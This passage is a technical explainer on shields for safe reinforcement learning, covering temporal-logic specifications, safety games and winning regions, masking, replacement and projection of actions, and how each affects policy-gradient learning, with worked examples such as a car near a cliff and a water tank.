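# Logical shields for learned policies: how rules keep a reinforcement learning agent safe, and what the inference costs

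## What a shield is and where logical inference enters

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns how to act by trying actions and collecting numerical rewards. A shield is a separate component that restricts or changes the agent's actions so that they respect a safety rule, such as that a drone must not hit a building or a water tank must not overflow. The rule is written as a logical formula or as a set of states that must never occur, and the shield uses logical inference to derive from it which actions are acceptable in the current situation. This inference takes a second or two for a small grid world, but for a world with many interacting parts, or a large set of uncertain rules, it can require more computation than any computer could perform.

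### The learning loop and its missing guarantee

At each step, the agent observes the current state and picks an action, then the environment moves to a new state and returns a reward. This loop is usually modeled as a Markov decision process (MDP), which has a set of states S, a set of actions A, a reward function R, and transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a), the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′. "Markov" refers to the simplifying assumption that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on earlier history.

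The agent learns a policy, π(a | s), which gives the probability of each available action in each state. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields* (Yang, Marra and colleagues, 2023) uses the example of a car whose policy in one state is 0.1 for doing nothing, 0.5 for accelerating, 0.1 for braking, 0.1 for steering left and 0.2 for steering right. The car draws its action from this distribution. Training adjusts the probabilities to raise the expected sum of rewards, E[Σ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ)], where the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, gives later rewards less weight.

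That sum does not rule out any action. The agent also has to explore, because it can only find out what an unfamiliar action does by taking it, so it has to crash to learn that crashes are penalized. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, trained a simulated car to drive round a block, with a penalty for every crash. Without a shield, the car's reward kept rising, but it was still crashing when the simulation ended. Newer training algorithms have not removed the problem. In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an unshielded agent trained with PPO, a widely used algorithm, had to cross a slippery grid world without sliding into lava. It reached a reasonable reward but kept violating the safety rule throughout training.

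Unshielded agents sometimes learn to be safe. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a review article in *Communications of the ACM*, includes a demonstration in which a delivery drone has to avoid a second drone that tries to hit it. The unshielded learner eventually avoided collisions and earned about as much reward as the shielded one. But it learned to do so by colliding, which is much less tolerable with real drones than in a simulator.

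The review sorts the remedies into shaping the reward, constraining a cost and blocking actions. Shaping the reward means subtracting points for harm, as in the car experiment. But the penalty is part of the same sum as the other rewards, so a large enough reward can outweigh it.

Constraining measures harm separately from reward. In a constrained MDP, each step has a cost C as well as a reward, and the agent maximises reward subject to E[Σ γ꜀ᵗ C(sₜ, aₜ)] ≤ d, where d is a budget and γ꜀ is a separate discount factor. Goodall, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli (2026), in *Formal Methods for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, point out that this limits the expected cost, not the cost of each run. If a crash has cost 1 and the budget is 0.01, a policy that crashes in one run out of a hundred is within budget. They also note that discounting lets a policy delay harm instead of avoiding it. With γ꜀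 = 0.99, a crash at step 500 counts less than a hundredth as much as a crash at the start.

A shield blocks unsafe actions when the agent chooses what to do, both during training and afterwards. It can do this without changing the reward.

### Before the choice or after it

A pre-shield gives the policy a list of allowed actions. If there is an obstacle ahead of the car, the list omits accelerating and the policy picks from the other four actions. A post-shield checks the action the policy has chosen and replaces it only if it is unsafe, for example with braking when the policy chose to accelerate. Alshiekh and colleagues call these "preemptive" and "post-posed" shielding. A pre-shield needs a learning algorithm that can accept a changing list of actions, whereas a post-shield can be added to an already trained policy, which needs no information about the shield.

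Neither kind helps in a state with no safe action. In that case, according to the review, the practical answer is to lower the safety requirement if possible.

A shield that always made a car brake would prevent most crashes but make the car useless. Designers therefore also want shields to be permissive, which means leaving as much freedom as possible to policies that are already safe and stepping in only when an action could lead to a violation.

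Control engineers had this idea well before machine learning took it up. *Supervisory Control of a Class of Discrete Event Processes* (Ramadge and Wonham, 1987) gave a theory of supervisors for systems that move from event to event, such as a factory line. A supervisor can disable some events but not others, such as a machine breakdown. Their 1989 survey, *The Control of Discrete Event Systems*, illustrates the theory with a cat and a mouse in a maze of five rooms. The supervisor cannot control one of the cat's doors, but it opens and closes the others so that the two animals never share a room and can always return to where they started. This supervisor, which would now be called a permissive pre-shield, leaves the animals as much freedom of movement as possible within those limits.

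*Shield Synthesis* (Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues, 2015) introduced shields for hardware designs too complex to verify in full. These are post-shields that must correct a wrong output within the same time step, because the circuit cannot pause for a check. Alshiekh and colleagues applied the construction to reinforcement learning in 2017. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods* (Fulton and Platzer, 2018) developed a related approach from theorem proving, using differential equations for a vehicle's motion instead of a finite list of states.

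### Writing the rule down

A safety specification is a formal statement of what must never happen. Its simplest form is a set of bad states. Rules about order or timing require a richer language, usually linear temporal logic (LTL), which describes sequences of events. LTL extends "and", "or" and "not" with the operators G ("always"), F ("eventually"), X ("at the next step") and U ("until").

Alshiekh and colleagues build the formula G(r ∨ X g) piece by piece. The letter r is true if r holds at the current step, and X g is true if g holds at the next step. The symbol ∨ means "or", so r ∨ X g requires at least one of the two. G extends this requirement to every step of the sequence. The whole formula means that whenever r does not hold at a step, g must hold at the next one.

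A system breaks this rule when a step without r is immediately followed by a step without g, and nothing that happens later can undo the violation. The rule is therefore a safety specification, which means that every sequence that violates it has a finite beginning after which all continuations violate it too. Goodall and colleagues illustrate the distinction with a small Pac-Man game. "Never meet the ghost", G ¬ghost, is a safety specification, but "Eventually collect the food", F food, is not, because the agent may still collect the food after any number of steps without it.

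Violations show up in finite time, so a monitor with finite memory can detect them. For G(r ∨ X g), the monitor only needs to store whether r was false at the previous step. Such a monitor is a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed set of memory states and rules for moving between them. Most shields that work from LTL begin by turning the formula into one.

### Rules about the present and models of the future

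Some shields need very little knowledge. Bloem and colleagues use the example of a traffic-light controller where a highway crosses a farm road. Two of their rules are that the roads must never both have green, and that both must have red when an emergency vehicle approaches. The shield can enforce these with just a truth table over the current signals. A third rule requires both roads to have red for a moment before green passes from one to the other. To enforce it, the shield must also keep track of what the lights last showed, so the table becomes an automaton, but the shield still needs no model of the traffic.

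Yang and colleagues write a driving shield as a probabilistic logic program, a set of logical rules over facts that are each true with a stated probability. The rules describe the present situation, and the shield does not need a full MDP of the road. One rule is that accelerating with an obstacle in front causes a crash with probability 0.9. To apply this rule, the shield uses a neural network's estimate, from the camera image, of whether an obstacle is there.

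Such rules cover only the consequences that their author wrote into them. Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a car heading for a cliff, which has to slow down long before the edge, when nothing is wrong yet. A shield can compute where the car must slow down only if it has a model of how the environment changes.

Their water tank example shows what the model contributes. The tank holds 100 litres and must neither overflow nor run dry. An open valve lets in between 1 and 2 litres a second, up to 1 litre a second flows out, and the valve must keep its setting for three seconds after each switch. The shield forbids opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres. This limit has to be inferred from the rules and the model together, because three seconds of inflow at 2 litres a second, with nothing flowing out, adds 6 litres. The method for deriving such limits treats the world as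 an opponent in a game that the shield must be able to win from every state it allows.

The model in this example is an abstraction, a coarse description that keeps only what matters for safety. The agent's task is to heat the water using little energy, and the agent is not told how energy use depends on the water level. The shield does not need that information. However, the abstraction must be conservative, meaning that everything the real tank can do must also be possible in the model. Extra possibilities make the shield more cautious than necessary, but a missing one is dangerous because the shield will permit an action whose bad outcome is not in the model.

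The strength of a shield's guarantee depends on its model of the environment. According to Goodall and colleagues, a conservative abstraction gives worst-case guarantees, and known transition probabilities give concrete bounds on the chance of harm. A model that the agent has learned from data supports only high-confidence or empirically calibrated guarantees. Fulton and Platzer's shield also checks its model. After every step, a monitor compares the observed motion with the equations behind the safety proof. While they match, the agent may choose only actions that the proof covers. If they don't match, the proof no longer applies, and the algorithm allows any action so that the agent can try to return to conditions the model describes.

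### Costs before use and costs at every decision

A shield requires computation once before use and again at every decision. The computation before use is either synthesis, which computes a shield from a specification and a model, or compilation, which turns a set of rules into a form that is fast to evaluate. If a car acts ten times a second, its shield has a tenth of a second for each decision. Half a second of inference per action would therefore make the shield unusable, though an hour of synthesis beforehand may be acceptable.

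The early examples do nearly all the work before run time. Alshiekh and colleagues synthesised the shield for the simulated car in 2 seconds and the one for the water tank in less than a second, on a desktop computer of the time. At run time, such a shield only tracks its current state and looks up the actions allowed in it. Fulton and Platzer also construct their proof once, using a theorem prover, and derive arithmetic formulas from it to evaluate at each step. Yang and colleagues compile their rules in advance too, but the probabilities of the facts change with every camera image, so each decision still requires a nontrivial calculation.

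Complexity theory studies how fast these computing demands grow. Ramadge and Wonham showed that computing a supervisor takes time polynomial in the number of states, meaning that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of that number. But the number of states grows exponentially with the number of components, so the computation is still slow for systems with many components. In an example from their survey, two users share a resource and each is idle, requesting it or using it, which gives 3 × 3 = 9 combined states. Twenty such users would have 3²⁰ combined states, about 3.5 billion.

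Suppose a set of rules mentions n facts, each true or false, and we want to know whether any combination of truth values satisfies all the rules. Checking one combination is quick, but finding one that works may mean searching through 2ⁿ of them. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which every yes answer can be checked quickly, given the right evidence. A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as every problem in NP, so a fast method for it would yield a fast method for all of them. Unless P = NP, meaning that every problem with quickly checkable answers can also be solved quickly, no algorithm solves all cases of an NP-hard problem in polynomial time.

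#P-complete (pronounced "sharp-P complete") problems are the hardest of those that involve counting how many combinations satisfy the rules. Counting them is at least as hard as finding out whether any exist, because anyone who knows the count also knows whether it is zero. Such problems arise in shields when the facts are uncertain, because the probability of staying safe is a weighted count, the sum of the probabilities of all combinations without a crash. With possible obstacles in front, to the left and to the right, there are eight combinations. With thirty uncertain facts there are more than a billion, and the sum has to be arranged cleverly to avoid going through them one at a time.

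Doubly exponential growth has an exponential in the exponent, as in 2 to the power 2ⁿ. For n = 3 that is 256, and for n = 6 it is about 18 billion billion. When an LTL formula is translated into an automaton, the automaton's size can in the worst case be doubly exponential in the length of the formula. All three terms describe worst cases, and particular problems can be far easier than the worst case for their class. For example, the automaton for G(r ∨ X g) has three states.

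## Shields that rule out every path to harm

The strictest shields allow an action only if the agent can avoid every bad state afterwards, whatever the environment does. Finding these actions requires planning ahead. The example of the car heading for a cliff is simple enough to work out by hand. The car is at distance d from the edge and has speed v, both whole numbers. At each step it brakes, holds its speed or accelerates, which changes v by −1, 0 or +1, and then it moves v units forward. It falls if d drops below 0.

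### Turning the rule into a game

Alshiekh and colleagues start by translating the specification into a safety automaton, a finite automaton in which some memory states count as safe and the rest as errors. At each step it reads an observation of the environment and the agent's action. A sequence of these inputs satisfies the specification if it never leads to an error state. The cliff rule, G(d ≥ 0), needs only one safe state and one error state. The water tank needs a larger automaton that also tracks how long the valve has kept its current setting.

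The designer then writes the conservative abstraction as a second automaton. It reads the same observations and actions, and it reaches its own error state only if the environment does something the model rules out. For the cliff, the abstraction has one state for each pair (d, v), and its transitions follow the movement rule above.

The product of the two automata is a game between the environment and the agent. Each game state pairs a state of the specification automaton with a state of the abstraction. The environment chooses what the agent observes, the agent chooses an action, and both automata change state accordingly. The agent loses if the specification automaton reaches an error state while the abstraction is still in a safe one. If the abstraction reaches an error state first, the real environment has departed from the model, and the agent wins. Alshiekh and colleagues call such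 a game state a "paradise state". When all paradise states are merged into one and all lost states into another, the water tank game has 602 states.

Treating the environment as an opponent ensures that the shield accounts for everything the environment could do, even if the real environment is not hostile.

### Working backwards from the edge

A state is dangerous if the environment can force a violation from it, whatever the agent does. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* describes how to find all such states by working backwards from the unsafe ones, in a version of the game where the agent moves first and the environment responds:

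D₀ = the unsafe states

Dᵢ₊₁ = Dᵢ ∪ {s : for every action in s, some response of the environment leads into Dᵢ}

The computation stops at a fixpoint, when a round adds no new states. The remaining states form the winning region W, from which the agent can avoid bad states for ever.

In the cliff example, the first round adds the state d = 0, v = 2. Even if the car brakes there, it moves one unit and goes over. The second round adds d = 2, v = 3, because braking leads to d = 0, v = 2. The third adds d = 5, v = 4, because braking leads to d = 2, v = 3. There the car is still five units from the edge and will not fall for another two steps, but no action can prevent the fall.

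A car at speed v that brakes at every step moves v − 1 units, then v − 2, and so on down to 0, for a total of v(v − 1)/2. The winning region is therefore all states with d ≥ v(v − 1)/2.

The last step is to find which actions the shield allows in each state of the winning region. These are the actions that keep the system in the region whatever the environment does next. Suppose the car has speed 2. If it brakes, it moves one unit at speed 1 and can then stop without moving further, so braking is safe when d is at least 1. If it holds its speed, it moves two units and needs one more to stop, so d must be at least 3. If it accelerates, it moves three units at speed 3 and needs another three to stop, so d must be at least 6.

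Now suppose the ground may be icy, so the car may slide one extra unit on any step in which it moves. Accelerating from speed 2 can then carry it four units, and stopping from speed 3 can take five more (three, then two), for a total of nine units.

| Action at speed 2 | New speed | Safe without sliding | Safe with possible sliding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brake | 1 | d ≥ 1 | d ≥ 2 |
| Hold speed | 2 | d ≥ 3 | d ≥ 5 |
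| Accelerate | 3 | d ≥ 6 | d ≥ 9 |

The shield is based on the worst case, so the limits in the last column are the same whether the car slides at every second step or once in a million steps. At d = 4 the shield blocks holding speed, although holding speed would be harmless on most days.

The water tank's limits arise in the same way. The shield prevents the valve from opening when the tank holds more than 93 litres. It also keeps an open valve open until the tank holds at least 4 litres, because up to 3 litres can drain after the valve closes before it may open again.

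### What the shield guarantees

If the conditions discussed below hold, the agent, the shield and the environment together never produce a sequence of events that violates the specification. This is true both in use and from the first step of training, when the policy may be close to random. Alshiekh and colleagues prove this without assuming anything about how good the policy is or how fast it learns, and they also prove that the shield always leaves at least one action available.

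Computing the winning region already accounts for later steps, so at run time the shield only has to check one step ahead. Every state in the region has at least one action that keeps the agent there. For example, a car at speed v with exactly v(v − 1)/2 units left before the cliff brakes and moves v − 1 units. It then has (v − 1)(v − 2)/2 units left, which is exactly the distance the cliff formula requires at its new speed. If the car starts in the region and every step keeps it there, it never reaches the edge.

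The shield also interferes as little as possible. It blocks an action only if the environment could then force a violation using behaviour that the abstraction allows. Because the rule is a safety specification, this violation would come after a finite number of steps. Alshiekh and colleagues construct an MDP that is consistent with everything the shield has observed and gives every finite sequence that the abstraction allows a probability above zero. In this MDP, the blocked action would carry some risk of violation whatever the agent did afterwards. A more permissive shield would therefore be unsafe in at least one environment that fits the abstraction. The real environment may not do everything the abstraction allows, though, and a designer who can rule out ice, for example, gets a shield that interferes less.

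In the original hardware setting, "as little as possible" also applied to how long the shield stays in control. Bloem and colleagues let a shield depart from the design's output for at most k consecutive steps after a violation becomes unavoidable. If the design commits a second violation during this recovery, the shield enters a fail-safe mode, which still enforces the rules but no longer minimizes departures from the design's output. Sometimes no such k exists, a problem that Humphrey, Könighofer and colleagues (2019) encountered in mission planning for drones. Their paper, *Synthesis of Admissible Shields*, proposes a shield that has no guaranteed recovery time but works with the system to hand back control as soon as possible.

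### Experiments with absolute shields

In 2017, Alshiekh and colleagues tested their shields in four settings. The first was a pair of grid worlds in which a robot had to visit coloured regions in a given order without hitting walls. In the 9 × 9 grid it also could not stay on a bomb for more than two steps in a row, and in the 15 × 9 grid it also had to avoid an opponent circling the centre. Only the unshielded robots received negative rewards, and the shielded ones tended to learn faster.

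The second setting was the simulated car driving round a block. The shield's only input was which side of the car was within 60 pixels of a wall. The car moved 3 pixels per step and could turn by at most 7.5 degrees, so when heading straight at a wall it needed a little over 20 pixels to turn parallel to it. A warning at 60 pixels was early enough, and the shielded car never crashed.

The third was *Seaquest*, an Atari game in which the player steers a submarine and picks up divers. The submarine had to surface before its oxygen ran out, and it was not allowed to surface with plenty of oxygen and no divers on board. The agent learned from the screen image alone, while the shield read the oxygen level, depth and number of divers directly from the emulator. The shielded agent broke neither rule and performed about as well as the unshielded one. In the fourth setting, the water tank, agents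 with and without a shield both found an optimal policy, but the shielded ones found it much sooner.

The proof already implies zero violations wherever the abstraction is correct, and in the grid worlds the abstraction was exact. The experiments add evidence that an agent can still learn well with a shield, at least on problems small enough for someone to write down the model.

More recent demonstrations have added opponents and wind. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes two, the first of which includes a hostile second drone. The shielded drone never violated the safety rule, and it settled on a good policy in a fraction of the time the unshielded one needed. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* reports a similar experiment from 2026 in which shielding made a larger difference. An agent had to reach a goal without being caught by an adversary on a fixed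 patrol route. The shield accounted for any move the adversary could make, and the shielded agent soon learned to reach the goal and kept avoiding capture. The unshielded agents' reward stayed low, and the adversary caught them throughout training. Both results are averages over five runs.

The second drone demonstration in the 2025 review shows that ruling out all risk can reduce an agent's reward. The drone had to deliver a package without hitting a building, and at each step there was a 5 per cent chance that the wind would push it off course. The shields looked 20 steps ahead and limited the probability of a crash to 0, 0.03 or 0.05. Without a shield, the drone learned to take the shortest route, through a narrow gap between buildings. With a limit of 0.03 or 0.05, it still flew between the buildings but slightly further from them. With a limit of 0, it flew all the way round and earned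 a lower final reward. The two shields that allowed some risk led to faster learning and higher reward than the zero-risk shield or no shield, but more violations than the zero-risk shield.

### When the conditions fail

The guarantee requires a conservative abstraction. Suppose the cliff shield's designer forgot about ice. At d = 3 and speed 2, the shield lets the car hold its speed because its model doesn't include sliding. If the car slides one extra unit, it ends up at d = 0, still at speed 2, and even braking takes it over the edge. Designers can guard against such errors by building in a margin. In *Safety Shielding under Delayed Observation*, Cano Córdoba, Palmisano and colleagues (2023) deliberately overestimated the cars' acceleration and underestimated their braking power for a shield in the driving simulator CARLA.

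A later experiment in *Seaquest* tested what happens without such a margin. In *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning*, Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues (2025) computed a shield on the assumption that the submarine uses one unit of oxygen per step under water. They trained agents with this shield for 10 million steps, using five random seeds, and the success rate in training was 100 per cent. When they changed the game so that oxygen ran out twice as fast once it fell to a certain level, the success rate dropped to zero. A shield computed from the correct oxygen model kept it at 100 per cent.

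The shield also needs the current state, but sensor and data-link delays can make the latest observation several steps old. On dry ground, the cliff shield could still compute the car's present position from the commands it has let through since that observation. If the car may slide, the shield has to allow for a slide at every step since then, so it must brake earlier. In CARLA, Cano Córdoba and colleagues found that longer delays made the shield brake earlier when a car approached a crossing while another car was free to brake or accelerate. The shield also switched on and off several times during one approach, because it kept braking for bad behaviour that did not happen. The shielded car avoided collisions in every situation they tried.

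According to *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, computing policies is hard or even undecidable (no algorithm can solve every case) when part of the state stays permanently hidden. A shield can still be safe if it blocks every unsafe action, though it may also block some safe ones.

Finally, the agent must start in the winning region, because outside it there is no safe action. Georgescu and colleagues describe a controller for a flooded mine that must run a pump after high water and switch it off after methane, since pumping could then cause an explosion. The two rules are compatible only if high water and methane never occur together. If they do, the rules conflict and the shield's behaviour is undefined. A shield that let the agent's own choice through in this situation had a 100 per cent success rate in training and zero in deployment. In a pedestrian crossing test, the CARLA shield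 also sometimes had no safe action left, because its model rounded continuous positions to discrete steps, although the car never broke the safety rule.

An agent outside the winning region may still avoid harm, because the environment may not respond in the worst possible way. On possibly icy ground, a car at d = 1 with speed 2 is outside the region. It survives if it brakes and does not slide, but it always falls if it holds its speed. Both actions count as losing in the game, because the environment can make the car fall after either one. The designer therefore has to supply a fallback, which can be a fixed action such as braking or landing. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* presents software that instead allows the actions with the lowest calculated risk. Either approach may be sensible, but the absolute guarantee no longer applies.

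Georgescu and colleagues repair the specification when this happens. When a monitor detects an event that breaks an assumption, the system pauses the agent, weakens the assumption until it fits what happened, and checks whether the game can still be won. If it cannot, the system weakens the rules too. In the mine, the repaired rule requires pumping after high water only if there is no methane. In *Seaquest*, the repair kept the oxygen rule and dropped some of the requirements to reach divers. Success rates stayed at 100 per cent in both, but they were measured against the repaired rules, so the guarantee covers less than it did before. Someone still has to decide which rules may be weakened.

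### Why "eventually" is harder

Checking one step at a time is enough for safety, but not for what logicians call liveness properties, which are requirements to eventually do something, such as reach a diver or collect the food in the Pac-Man game. A shield can block actions that would make the goal unreachable, such as flying a drone until its battery is too low for the rest of the trip. But suppose the cliff car has to reach the edge eventually and is standing still at d = 5. Standing still for one more step never makes the edge unreachable, so the shield allows it every time, and the car may stand there forever.

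To enforce the goal, the shield would have to make the car move at some point, but no matter when it stepped in, the agent might have moved by itself a little later. A deadline solves this, because "reach the target within 30 minutes" is a safety property. Alternatively, under the assumption that the agent sometimes tries allowed actions at random, it can be enough for the shield to keep the goal within reach.

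Georgescu and colleagues prove only that, under their shields, every "eventually" goal remains achievable from each state the agent visits. The shield does not make the agent achieve it. Even this weaker guarantee can require extra assumptions about the environment. When they added the goal that high water must always be cleared eventually, the game became unwinnable, because methane might be present forever and the pump could never run. They had to assume that methane-free periods of two steps would keep recurring.

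### Limits on speed, acceleration and jerk

An agent can stay in safe positions and still move dangerously. A car may stop before a wall but brake so hard that it injures its passengers. *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety* (Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner, 2026) extends safety games to rules about motion. With a time step of 1, speed is the first difference of the positions, sₜ − sₜ₋₁, and acceleration is the second, sₜ − 2sₜ₋₁ + sₜ₋₂. The third is jerk, the change in acceleration, and the fourth is snap, the change in jerk. A rule of order k restricts the k-th difference, which depends on k + 1 successive positions.

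In the cliff example, the model prevented the car from braking by more than one unit per step. A rule can impose the same restriction on a car that is able to stop dead but whose passengers cannot tolerate a change in speed of more than one unit per step. Written as a second-order rule, this restriction gives the same limits of 1, 3 and 6 at speed 2. The method is also the same, except that each game state is now a short history of positions. For a rule of order k, the shield has to remember the last k positions. Cano and colleagues prove that a shield sometimes needs this much memory, using a game in which the agent sees one bit of information, passes through a corridor of identical cells and must then reproduce the bit.

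The shields were tested on a simulated vehicle in two grid worlds, one with a wall at the end and one with an obstacle in the way. The vehicle always chose the fastest forward motion that the shield allowed, so it kept pressing against the limits. The table gives the average number of times per run that the vehicle violated the first limit each shield left out.

| Limits the shield enforced | First limit left out | Violations, wall | Violations, obstacle |
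|---|---|---|---|
| Position, speed | Acceleration | 2.50 | 5.15 |
| Position, speed, acceleration | Jerk | 2.35 | 6.55 |
| Position, speed, acceleration, jerk | Snap | 0.75 | 4.80 |
| All five | None | 0 | 0 |

The vehicle never broke a limit that its shield enforced. As the order rose, it avoided high speeds and sharp turns, and its runs tended to take longer. But adding a limit could increase violations of another limit that the shield didn't enforce. In the wall world, the vehicle averaged 5.45 snap violations per run when the shield limited only position and speed, and 8.25 when it also limited acceleration.

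## Masking, replacing and projecting actions, and the effect on learning

Once a shield has identified the safe actions, it can mask the unsafe ones so that the policy never picks them, replace an unsafe choice with some safe action, or project an unsafe choice onto the nearest safe action. All three methods let only safe actions reach the environment, so they give the same safety guarantee. But they affect learning differently, and a shield that doesn't suit the training algorithm can leave the agent with a worse policy or stop it from learning at all.

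### What each method does to the policy

Masking is the usual form of a pre-shield. It sets the probability of every unsafe action to zero and rescales the rest so that they add up to 1 again. For each safe action a,

π_m(a | s) = π(a | s) / Σ_b π(b | s), where b runs over the safe actions.

With replacement, the policy draws an action a as usual. The environment receives a if it is safe and ψ(s) otherwise, where ψ is a rule that supplies a safe action for each state. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) describes two common rules. One uses a failsafe controller, such as one that always brakes, and the other draws a safe action at random. The table applies these methods to the car from the first section when an obstacle ahead makes accelerating unsafe.

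| Action | Original policy | Masking | Replacement by braking | Replacement at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.225 |
| Accelerate | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Brake | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.225 |
| Steer left | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.225 |
| Steer right | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.325 |

Masking keeps the policy's relative preferences, so steering right remains twice as likely as steering left. A shield that makes the policy draw again until it gets a safe action produces the same probabilities as masking. Alshiekh and colleagues also let the agent submit a ranked list of actions. Their shield executes the highest-ranked safe action and chooses another action only if the whole list is unsafe.

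Projection needs a notion of distance between actions, so it suits continuous actions such as forces and steering angles. The shield executes the action â that solves

minimise ‖â − a‖² subject to â being safe.

Suppose an action is a pair (x, y), where x is acceleration and y is how sharply the car turns left, and the car skids unless x + 2y ≤ 4. The policy proposes (3, 3), for which x + 2y = 9, so it exceeds the limit by 5. The shortest way back to the limit is along the direction (1, 2), which is perpendicular to the boundary. Each step of (1, 2) lowers x + 2y by 1² + 2² = 5, so one step is enough, and the car executes (2, 1). For any single linear constraint c·a ≤ b, the same reasoning gives

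â = a − max(0, c·a − b) / (c·c) × c.

With several linear constraints, the shield has to solve a small optimisation problem called a quadratic program, which takes polynomial time.

The constraints can come from reachability analysis. For a given action, the shield computes a set that encloses every state the system could reach under bounded disturbances, and accepts the action if the whole set is safe. For example, if an action will put a drone at a height of 8 metres, give or take 1.5, the drone stays under a 10-metre ceiling and the shield accepts the action. Kochdumper and colleagues (2023) used this idea to build a projection for systems with nonlinear motion. Krasowski and colleagues report that it leads to a quadratic problem with polynomial constraints and some whole-number variables, which is generally much harder to solve than an ordinary quadratic program. Kochdumper and colleagues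 nevertheless demonstrated it on highway driving, a physical model racing car and two simulated drone tasks.

Solving such problems at every step can be too slow when actions have many dimensions. *FAITH* (2026) trains a neural network to output the correction directly, but safety then depends on the network's accuracy. According to Krasowski and colleagues, Cheng and colleagues (2019) first used a network to shift the action towards safety, and ran the exact optimisation only if the shifted action was still unsafe. This saved time and kept the safety guarantee.

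### Why masking gives a valid gradient

Many training algorithms adjust a policy by following a gradient. The policy is usually a neural network that gives each action a score, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. After the agent takes action a in state s and collects a return G (the discounted sum of later rewards), training moves the network's parameters in the direction G ∇ log π(a | s). This makes actions with high returns more likely.

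*A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Huang and Ontañón, 2020) gives an example with four equally likely actions. If the agent takes the first and receives a reward of 1, the gradient for the four scores is (0.75, −0.25, −0.25, −0.25). If the third action is forbidden, the mask replaces its score with a large negative number, such as −100,000,000, so softmax gives it a probability of practically zero. The gradient becomes (0.67, −0.33, 0, −0.33), so the update no longer changes the forbidden action's score.

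They proved that this is the correct gradient for the masked policy. In any state, the mask either leaves a score unchanged or sets it to a constant. Both operations are differentiable, so the masked policy is a differentiable function of the network's parameters, as the standard policy gradient theorem requires. The proof applies if training computes the gradient from the same masked probabilities that the agent drew its action from.

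Huang and Ontañón also compared masking with penalties in a small strategy game, where an agent selects a unit and sends it to harvest resources. The mask removed moves that the game does not allow, not dangerous ones. On the largest map, only about 2 of the 576 squares held a unit the agent could select. The masked agents scored 40 points on every map size. Agents that lost points for invalid moves reached 40 on the smallest map with the best penalty setting, but averaged no more than 1 point on the larger maps.

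### How a mismatch leads to a worse policy

Yang and colleagues point out that many shielded agents draw actions from the shielded policy but compute the gradient from the unshielded one. This can go wrong. For example, suppose a car can steer left for a reward of −1, steer right for −2, or accelerate, which the shield forbids. The episode ends after one action, so the best safe policy always steers left.

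Every reward is negative, so each update makes the action just taken less likely and the others more likely. The shield always blocks accelerating, so its probability in the unshielded policy rises towards 1. Left and right become rare in that policy, but the shield still makes the car choose between them. Each time the car steers left, the score for left falls by about 1, and each time it steers right, the score for right falls by about 2. These effects balance when the car steers left twice as often as right, so learning settles there, with an average reward of −4/3 instead of −1.

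Yang and colleagues explain the problem in terms of off-policy learning, in which one policy chooses the actions and training updates another. These methods reliably find the best policy only if the first policy sometimes tries every action that the second might take. Shielding breaks this condition because the shielded policy never takes forbidden actions. To fix this, they take the gradient through the shield as well as the policy.

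Let Z be the total probability that the unshielded policy gives to safe actions. For a safe action, log π = log π_m + log Z, so the mismatched gradient is the correct one plus an error of G ∇ log Z. On average, this error equals the expected return times ∇ log Z. Many algorithms subtract an estimate of the expected return from G to reduce noise. If that estimate were exact, the error would average to zero, and the car in the example would learn to steer left.

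This may be why the mismatch did little damage in the strategy game. Huang and Ontañón used PPO, which makes such a subtraction, to train some agents with the mismatched gradient. These agents scored 38.5 on the largest map and 40 or more on the others. But on the largest map they needed 49 per cent of the training time to solve the task, compared with 18 per cent for correct masking, and their policies changed far more between updates.

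### Why a fixed shield preserves convergence

Alshiekh and colleagues reach what looks like the opposite conclusion, that algorithms which converge without a shield also converge with one. Their argument treats the shield as part of the environment. With a post-shield φ that turns the proposed action a into φ(s, a), the agent faces a new MDP with

P′(s′ | s, a) = P(s′ | s, φ(s, a)) and R′(s, a) = R(s, φ(s, a)).

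If a shield replaces "accelerate" with "brake" when there is an obstacle ahead, the agent is learning in a new MDP, where choosing "accelerate" in those states makes the car brake. A pre-shield also creates a new MDP, by removing the unsafe actions from each state. Any algorithm that converges on all MDPs will converge on both.

The shield has to be fixed for this to work, so the argument does not cover a shield that someone repairs or loosens during training, at least until the changes stop. The shield may choose replacements at random, but the probabilities must not change over time. The agent must also be able to observe any memory the shield uses. In the water tank, the shield keeps track of how long the valve has held its setting. If the agent cannot see this, the same proposal can have different results in what looks like the same state.

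Both results are correct because they concern different updates. In the new MDP, the agent draws a proposal from the unshielded policy, and training updates the probability of that proposal. Masking with the correct gradient is also consistent, because it uses the masked policy both to draw the action and to compute the update. The mismatch arises when the shielded policy determines the action but training treats it as a draw from the unshielded policy.

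Training can converge to a poor policy. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, prove that the final policy can be as good as the best safe policy if the shield is perfect, meaning that it changes an action only when the action could take the agent out of the winning region. The best safe policy proposes only safe actions, so a perfect shield never changes them, and the policy earns the same return in the new MDP. No other policy can earn more there, because any policy combined with the shield is also a safe policy. If training gets within ε of the best return in the new MDP, the policy and shield together are therefore within ε of the best safe policy's return.

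The proof assumes that every episode starts in the winning region and does not show how long learning takes. Exact shields of this kind are also impractical for systems with more than about six continuous dimensions. Oh and colleagues used learned approximations for a simulated car with over 40 inputs. One version simulated each proposed action, followed by a fallback manoeuvre, to check that the car could still come to a stop. It had no violations in five training runs on each of two tasks, and its policies earned returns at least as high as those of unshielded ones. Another version relied on a network's estimate of safety and had some violations, though fewer than the unshielded agents.

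### Which action should get the reward

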